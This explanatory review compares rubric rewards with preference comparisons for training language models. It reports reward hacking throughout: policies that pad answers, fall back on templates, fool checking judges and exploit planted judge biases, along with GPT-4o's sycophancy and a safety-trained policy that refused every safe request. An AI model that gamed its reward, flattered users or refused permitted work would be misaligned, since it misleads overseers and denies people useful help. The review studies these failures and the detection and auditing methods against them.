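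A more accurate judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. After medical training with gpt-oss-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

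This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% concerned verified correctness or things to avoid. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, and the trained model's answers became much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the rubrics. But the panel preferred the shorter answers, so a bias towards length can't explain its holistic verdicts.

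No 2026 study appears to train one policy on rubrics and another on preferences using the same prompts, and follow both past their peaks. Mahmoud and colleagues come closest, but they used holistic comparison only to test the policy. A policy trained on the panel's holistic verdicts might have learned to exploit those instead. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic judges, describes how policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them. These policies reached an 89.6% win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2.

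### Rubric Dropout

Scale AI publicised a partial remedy in September 2026. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on different prompts and rubrics, taken from HealthBench's hard subset and the science benchmark ResearchQA. Both gpt-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked these answers. They used Claude's score as their estimate of true quality, but Claude costs 20 times as much as gpt-4o-mini, too much to mark every training answer.

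In medical training with the 8B model, the score Claude gave the answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score gpt-4o-mini gave the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

Harsher marking alone wouldn't explain why Claude's scores fell while the other judge's rose, because it would lower Claude's scores throughout. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the fall could have another cause, which is that Claude's errors changed along with the policy's style. No people graded the answers, but the switch to templates suggests that the answers did get worse.

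Their remedy is to score the answers at each training step on a random part of the rubric. For the client replies, one step might leave out the apology, so A and B get 6/6 and C gets 5/6. The next might leave out the delivery date, so A and B get 4/4 and C gets 2/4. They score all the answers in a group on the same criteria so that the scores are comparable.

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, leaving out criteria at random shrinks every answer's average advantage by the same factor. It also adds noise, particularly when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion gets no reward when that criterion is left out, while an answer that is better on many criteria stays ahead at almost every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

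The table gives Claude's scores for the 8B model. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped at each step | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the science criteria dropped, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak of 67.5 would have a better model than one who used dropout and kept going.

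The paper reports gains from dropout of up to 3 points on medical prompts and 7 on science prompts. The 3-point gain comes from a 4B model that scored 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without it. A second run with the same dropout settings scored only 23.1, so the medical gains may be just variation between runs. The science gain is larger, but it comes from single runs.

Many rubrics also repeat a requirement. One, about an elbow injury in young children, gives credit for the usual age range in several ways and for the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late averages. The 2.8 again depends on which of the repeated 4B runs are compared.

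Dropout can't distinguish client replies A and B, because both meet whichever criteria remain. It makes the existing criteria harder to exploit but can't add a missing one. Since Claude also graded against rubrics, the experiment might not detect a loss of quality that those rubrics didn't cover.

### Why errors among the best answers do most damage

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) examines which errors in a reward matter most. It models training as multiplying the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescaling the results to add up to 1, where r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, training boosts an answer with a reward of 1 about 22,000 times as much as one with a reward of 0. Errors among low-scoring answers then hardly matter, because the policy almost never produces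 those answers.

Zhang and colleagues define an answer's true quality as its rank among the original model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They assume that the reward spreads answers evenly over the same range but may put them in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of the answer with reward u, the trained policy's average quality is:

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

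This is also the policy's chance of beating a random answer from the original model. To see how different errors affect it, we can calculate it for a correct reward, a reward that reverses the order of the worst half of answers, and a reward that reverses the order of the best half.

| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
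| 5 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Reversing the ranking of the worst half of answers does almost no harm, but reversing the best half makes quality rise and then fall, as in the experiments with a gold reward model. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly is nearly as good as a perfect one under moderate optimisation. Their theorem assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards, so it doesn't cover exploitation of a judge that overrates a particular style.

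Zhang and colleagues' argument is entirely about ranking answers correctly, which is what comparisons record, yet they propose a rubric as the remedy. They explain that a policy rarely writes excellent answers early in training, so examples of such answers have to come from stronger models. A reward model trained on those examples may learn the stronger models' surface style, whereas a rubric rewards only the qualities it lists.

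GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. A judge uses it to score a pool of strong answers, and GPT-4.1 then examines the top two and revises the rubric to distinguish between them. Repeating this focuses the rubric on differences between the best answers. As in OnlineRubrics, nobody records which of the two answers is better.

In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for recommending urgent imaging. Only one answer did so, and it won by 25 to 22 out of 27. The winning answer also got credit for noting that other cranial nerves might be affected, but the version printed in the paper, which may be shortened, names only one nerve. Adding criteria gives the judge more chances to make such mistakes.

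Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences and used them with the same health prompts, starting policy and GRPO settings.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model, the starting policy's own answers | 26.8% | 30.4 |
| Preference model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4% | 28.0 |
| Preference model, both sets of answers | 30.7% | 30.3 |
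| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Rubric revised with four pairs from a range of strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

A rubric written from the prompt alone was no better than the preference model trained on the policy's own answers. Rubrics did better only when they were refined by contrasting excellent and varied answers. But the preference models learned from only one or two pairs per prompt and never saw the varied answers used to refine the best rubric. They were also 8B models, while GPT-4.1-mini checked the rubrics. The evaluation may also have favoured rubrics, because GPT-4.1 both wrote them and decided the win rates, and HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that refinement improves rubrics than that rubrics beat preferences.

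Even the refined rubrics ranked the best answers poorly. On pairs of strong answers, the rubric built from varied examples matched GPT-4.1's choice 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the initial rubric, with ties counted as errors. GPT-4.1 could have ranked the answers directly by comparing them during training, but that would have cost more, and the researchers didn't try it.

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with one pair, peaked early and declined rapidly. The best rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how policies trained against a preference model perform over longer runs, so their claim that rubrics mitigate over-optimisation is based on comparing better rubrics with worse ones.

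### Noticing and correcting each failure

A rubric judge's mistakes are the easiest of these failures to find and correct. A stronger judge can re-mark the same answers and identify each criterion the first judge wrongly credited. Changing the judge used in training also helps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy trained with gpt-4o-mini as the judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120B as the judge was still improving when training ended.

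The judge used to check a model has to be different enough from the judge used to train it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that rubric training raised coverage by 17.7 points and lowered scores on a separate set of physician criteria by 8.2 when the checking judge came from the same model family as the training judge. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the checking judge, the gain was only 5.5 points and the loss was 28.1.

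Developers can also look for reward hacking without a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use them to decide when to stop. Another option is auditing the training run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an automated detector and a test bed that plants known biases in a judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and that an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six runs.

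A gap in the rubric is harder to notice, because even an accurate judge's score goes up as the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found the gap by asking for holistic comparisons. Developers can then write a criterion for what is missing, but that may not be enough. "Contains no irrelevant detail" is harder to check than "names a person to contact", and in RubricHub's experiments, including negative criteria lowered the HealthBench score.

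With a preference-trained reward model, new comparisons can show that the policy is getting worse, but not which feature of its answers the reward model overrates. Developers can collect preferences on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Zhang and colleagues call this the standard remedy, but say it is costly and slow. Retraining works only if the people comparing the answers dislike what the policy has learned to do.

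When raters like a fault, as users seem to have liked GPT-4o's sycophancy, new comparisons can favour the fault instead of exposing it. This is the hardest failure to notice from the data alone. OpenAI reversed the sycophantic update about a day after recognising the problem, but recognising it required judging the model by a standard other than users' approval.

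## Which tasks favour rubrics and which favour rankings

For some behaviour, developers already have a standard that doesn't depend on what users like. For example, a company writes down which requests its model should refuse and how it should refuse them. Rules like these are the easiest to turn into a rubric, while graphic design and fiction are among the hardest tasks to write one for.

### Safety rules and format instructions

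OpenAI tested written rules as a reward before rubric training became common. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a policy that sorts requests into three groups. The model should comply with the first, briefly refuse the second, and sympathetically decline the third, which includes requests for methods of self-harm.

The researchers broke this policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgemental language". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The reward adds these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model, which had learned from preferences about helpfulness:

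total reward = preference score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is the probability of one statement or of a combination of them, and each w is a weight. The researchers also use the policy to create the data for setting the weights. Under the policy, a polite refusal is better than a judgemental one, so a model can write answers of both kinds and the researchers know the right order without asking anyone. They chose the weights with the aim of putting the better answer at least one point ahead. If the preference model scores a judgemental refusal at 2.0 and a polite one at 1.5, the rules have to favour the polite one by at least 1.5.

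For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained another policy on annotators' ratings. The annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, and the researchers converted the ratings into preference pairs. Members of the team then checked the policies' answers without knowing which policy produced them.

| Source of the reward | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
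|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With annotators' safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

On a combined score that weights both measures equally, the policy trained with rules scored 97.1 and the one trained on annotators' data scored 91.7. A developer who cared mainly about preventing unsafe answers would still choose the annotators' data. On unsafe requests from real conversations, an automated check found unsafe content in about 4% of the rule-trained policy's answers and 0.2% of the annotator-trained policy's.

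Some of the annotators' disadvantage came from which answers they had compared. The first policy trained on their data refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the reward model having seen few examples of wrong refusals, since only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among the low-rated answers. They added refusals by hand and retrained it, and the table shows the corrected version. A rule against refusing safe requests applies to every answer the policy writes, whether or not the data includes a refusal.

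Format instructions are simpler still, because a program can count paragraphs or look for a required word. Other instructions need a judge who understands the context, and Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026) recommend expert-written rubrics for them in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. All three work for Surge AI, which benefits from demand for expert judgement, but Viswanathan and colleagues also found in their experiment that checklists worked best for such instructions.

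### Medicine and research reports

A doctor can write much of the rubric for a medical question before seeing any answers, because the required advice depends on the patient. Someone with chest pain spreading down the left arm needs to call an ambulance, and an answer that leaves this out is bad even if it's well written. The doctor can also foresee many dangerous errors, such as recommending two drugs that patients shouldn't take together.

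The same argument applies to research reports. The question "does this drug lower blood pressure?" largely determines which trials a report has to cover, and a rubric can also require a source for each claim.

Omissions are easier to list than errors, however, because a question has a limited number of essential points and an answer can be wrong in more ways than a rubric can list. The *ConRub-Med* answer with the unit-conversion error, for example, met every criterion. A developer could add the criterion "contains no false claims", but the judge would then have to find the error without help, which specific criteria were meant to avoid.

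Developers have used rubric rewards most in medicine. Gunjal and colleagues raised scores on HealthBench by training with rubrics instead of plain ratings. The most serious counter-example is a medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which rubric training made answers longer and less accurate.

### Professional work

Some professional tasks have an answer that an expert knows in advance. Scale AI describes a rubric for analysing a tax case in West Virginia. Its criteria include applying the right section of the state code, explaining that the "true object" of the service was counting inventory, not processing data, and covering the court's analysis of the taxpayer's equipment and software. Anyone who has read the ruling can write these criteria and mark an answer against them.

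The ruling wouldn't settle whether the taxpayer should appeal. Two memos could state the law correctly and give opposite advice, and a lawyer would have to weigh the cost, the chance of winning and the client's patience. A rubric can require a memo to discuss all of these, but the memo can still do so badly.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark instead has experts compare pieces of professional work without knowing who or what produced them. This lets an expert consider everything that makes one piece more useful than another, including qualities nobody listed. But a comparison alone doesn't show why the expert preferred one piece or whether either was good enough.

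*JudgmentBench* gives only modest support for preferring comparisons on similar legal work, since much of their advantage was associated with length. A law firm could reasonably use a rubric to check that a closing checklist is complete and comparisons to choose between two negotiating strategies, but the study didn't test dividing the work this way.

### Graphic design

Image generators still learn mainly from preferences over photo-like pictures, with one overall verdict per pair, according to *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026). The accompanying dataset, released in May 2026, contains professional designers' preferences on nine separate criteria. For each prompt, four image generators each produced a design, such as a poster or logo, and five designers compared every pair on one criterion. Ten designers took part, in two groups of five, and each criterion had its own 80 prompts.

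The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. We can calculate from tau how often two designers chose the same image. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

| Criterion | Kendall's tau | Pairs on which two designers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Requested text appears correctly | 0.224 | 61% |
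| Requested layout | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference (two groups) | 0.159 and 0.163 | 58% |
| Quality of the typography | 0.119 | 56% |
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |

These figures are low, but agreement was above chance on every criterion. It was similar to agreement among people ranking sushi or films, and lower than agreement among people judging the quality of photo-like images.

Designers agreed most on criteria they could check against the request. In the table's two rows on type, their agreement exceeded chance by nearly twice as much on whether the text was correct as on whether the typography was good. So comparisons gave the clearest signal on the criteria that would be easiest to write into a rubric.

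The designers couldn't declare a tie, which may have lowered agreement. If two posters both spell the headline correctly, a designer asked which has the more accurate text has to guess or judge by some other quality. With a yes-or-no criterion, the designer could mark both correct.

Zhu and colleagues then tested six existing general models, prompted to compare the images, and three existing specialised scorers as judges. These nine models agreed with the majority of the five designers on only 49.9% to 54.3% of pairs. The best, HPSv2.1, had been trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of other generated images.

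The order of the images caused much of the prompted judges' trouble. Depending on the model, 44% to 87% of verdicts stayed with the same position when the researchers swapped the two images. When a judge chose the same image both times, it agreed with the designers on 55% to 66% of pairs. Within the Qwen family, larger models had less position bias but were no more accurate overall.

To show how far the judges fall short, Zhu and colleagues report that a single designer agreed with the majority of the five designers 74.1% of the time. This figure is inflated because the designer's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would each be in the majority about 69% of the time. The designers voted 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. These splits imply that a designer agreed with the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting ties as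 half.

Against that figure, the best existing model was about 6 points short, not 20. A small model trained on TASTE reached 61.1%, roughly what we would expect from another designer. The two figures come from slightly different tests, but they suggest that a modest number of designers' comparisons taught the model something that a much larger set of other people's had not.

Comparisons can fail on design tasks too. In the ARGO study, a reward model preferred a web page with broken buttons. A designer who sees only a picture of a page can't notice such a fault.

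### Fiction

Mu and colleagues expected their rules to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggested leaving qualities like overall coherence to preference data. *LitBench* (2026), a study of short stories, partly supports them. Fein, Russo and colleagues collected stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to shared prompts. They paired stories so that the preferred one had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later, and balanced the pairs by length. This gave 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs.

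The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of test pairs, while a much smaller reward model trained on such pairs reached 78%. The prompt gave the judges criteria, so this comparison tested general criteria against preference data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, and newer judges might do better.

A judge trained to name only the winner also reached 78%, while one trained to explain its choice first reached only 72%.

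Fein and colleagues also looked for qualities that a reader could name, such as introspection and emotional resonance, and used them in a simple model to predict the votes. This model was right on 61.2% of pairs, about 40% of the full reward model's improvement over guessing. The qualities behind the remaining improvement may be hard to put into words, or the simple model may have been too crude to capture them.

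The trained reward model was less useful on stories written by models. For each of 40 prompts, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote many stories, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Readers agreed with its choice only 56.4% of the time, even though these were the stories it scored furthest apart. Training a policy requires ranking model-written stories, so the 78% on human stories overstates how much the reward model would help.

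### Academic prose

Comparison and rubrics both seemed to fail in an experiment on academic writing that Meta published in September 2026. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from each of a set of published computer-science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote replacements of about the same length. The two models then compared the replacements with the originals in both orders, without a rubric.

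The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each paper. The machine-written section won every time when judged by these rubrics.

The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so they rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised authors for details they had deliberately left out. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics were similarly biased towards including more.

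Li and colleagues assume that the expert's section is the better one. This is reasonable for well-written papers, but it means the percentages measure disagreement with that assumption rather than with readers' verdicts.

The remedy's labels rely on the same assumption. Each training pair contains an expert's section and a model's section, with the expert's marked as better. One model generates rubrics and scores both sections, and another revises the instructions for writing rubrics to raise the expert's score relative to the other section's. On held-out papers, expert sections went from an average of 4.2 points behind model sections to 2.8 points ahead within seven rounds. The revised rubrics reward including only what belongs in the section.

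Meta's expert-aligned rubrics are made from preference data. Each pair records that one text is better than another, even though nobody compared the two. An untrained judge made mistakes in either format, and labelled pairs corrected the rubric, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics suit prose better than preferences do.

The rubrics could reward human writing rather than good writing. To test this, the researchers compared GPT-5.6's sections with sections from human papers of varying quality. The human lead was 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium and 0.37 for low, so the rubrics seem to respond to quality. But even the low-quality papers scored higher than GPT-5.6, as we would expect if the rubrics also favoured human writing in general.

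Li and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3.5-27B, making new rubrics as the policy improved. They tested it on three sets of rubrics, with expert writing fixed at 10, and took the lowest of the three scores. Training raised this score from 8.1 to 9.6, ahead of every other model. However, the policy had trained on two of the sets, and on the third it only tied with Claude Opus 5.5. Its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0 after the first round of training, then recovered with further training.

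In blind comparisons on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained policy to the untrained one by 16 to 2, and on stories by 19 to 1. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that these 38 judgements were the human evidence for the claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, to have "solved the AI slop problem". The judgements show an improvement over the starting model, but don't compare the policy with experts or with a policy trained directly on preferences.

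The method worked less well on Wikipedia sections, where the trained policy's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect that the judge used in training was too weak.

The story experiment also shows how much a good rubric can leave out. Training raised the average sentence length from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories. Li and colleagues then added a program that rewarded sentence lengths, punctuation and other features close to the human author's. The average fell to 20 words. Most readers would notice that change, but the rubric had no way to measure it, and the rubric score was 8.2 both times.

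### The features that decide

The table lists features that help decide which kind of data suits a task. "Experiment" means someone has tested the claim, at least indirectly, and "argument" means it follows from reasoning or from measurements made for another purpose.

| Feature | Favours rubrics | Favours comparisons | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether experts can list good qualities beforehand | They can, as with safety rules | They can't, as with fiction | Experiment, indirect: Mu and colleagues on safety, Fein and colleagues on stories |
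| Whether an answer must meet a minimum standard | It must | Only the best available answer matters | Argument: comparisons have no pass mark |
| How close the answers are in quality | Far apart | Close, if the judge ignores irrelevant differences | Experiment: model judges often tie or misjudge answers they score separately |
| Whether someone must give reasons | Yes, as in an exam appeal | No | Argument |
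| Whether experts agree | They agree on the criteria | They disagree, and the data keeps each expert's choice | Argument: Zhu and colleagues measured agreement but didn't test rubrics |
| What each judgement costs | Many answers per prompt, which a model can check | A few answers, which an expert can compare quickly | Argument, from annotation times |

Disagreement makes both kinds of data less reliable, so the row on agreement needs some explanation. If three designers prefer one poster and two prefer the other, a rubric written by one of them reflects only that designer's view. Recording each designer's choice separately preserves the 3–2 split, and a reward model can learn that the first poster wins 60% of the time. Zhu and colleagues trained their reward model this way. But a developer could also record the disagreement by collecting a rubric from each designer.

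Averaging the votes makes sense only if the designers share some common taste, even a weak one. If they belong to opposing camps, the average may satisfy nobody. Zhu and colleagues rule out opposing camps because the majority's preferences formed cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) no more often than random choices would, and on several criteria less often. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, since two camps with exactly opposite rankings would produce no cycles either.

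Cost depends on how often the developer can reuse the expert's work. The TASTE designers earned about $90 an hour and took about 2.4 minutes to rank four designs on one criterion, including time to learn the task. Each ranking cost about $3.60, or 60 cents per pair. Mu and colleagues used only 518 human-labelled answers to tune the grader that applied their rules, and it could then mark every answer the policy wrote. Developers can also reuse rankings by training a reward model on them, but this takes more rankings, and they go out of date when the policy or the rules change.

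Features of the same task can also favour different methods. A medical answer has to be safe, which favours a rubric, but once training has made most answers safe, the small differences that remain favour rankings.

### A threshold with comparison above it

Developers can respond to that conflict by using both kinds of data in one reward. Mu and colleagues did this by adding a rule-based score to a preference score. Adding rules to a reward model trained on the annotators' safety data reduced wrongful refusals by about 16 percentage points. Wrongful refusals were slightly more common when safety prompts were scored with the rules alone than when both scores were used.

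A weakness of adding the two scores is that a high preference score can make up for a broken rule. Suppose the earlier example had a fourth reply, D, which is the most charming but omits the new delivery date. It meets the other three criteria and earns 4/7 from the rubric. An expert who overlooks the omission ranks D first, followed by B, A and C. If we add each reply's win share to its rubric score, D gets 1.57 and A gets 1.33, although A is fit to send and D isn't.

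The developer prevents this with a threshold, marking some criteria as required (here the date and the cause of the delay) and comparing only the replies that meet them. A reply that fails earns 0, and one that passes earns 1 plus its share of wins against the other passing replies.

| Reply | Required criteria | Sum of rubric score and win share | Threshold, then comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | 1.33 | 1.5 |
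| B | met | 1.67 | 2 |
| C | met | 0.71 | 1 |
| D | not met | 1.57 | 0 |

Early in training, every reply might fail and earn 0, which would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. The developer can avoid this by giving failed replies their rubric score, so that D earns 4/7 instead of 0. A failed reply always scores below 1, so it still can't outscore one that passes.

Ban and colleagues' check for known exploits has a similar role for images. *ConRub-Med* is stricter than a threshold because it compares answers only when every answer in the group has the same rubric score.

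A judge's mistakes do more harm under a threshold than under an ordinary weighted sum, because one mistake can reject a good answer instead of only lowering its score. If the judge wrongly fails good answers on each required criterion 5% of the time, independently, it will reject about 10% of them when there are two required criteria and about 19% when there are four. The list of required criteria therefore has to be short and easy to check.

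The comparisons above the threshold also have to come from a judge who shares experts' taste. On TASTE, an untrained model judge would have ranked the passing designs little better than at random. On Meta's academic papers, it would usually have rewarded the machine-written section over the expert's. Even with better criteria for the threshold, the developer would still need comparisons by experts, or a judge trained on their choices or writing.
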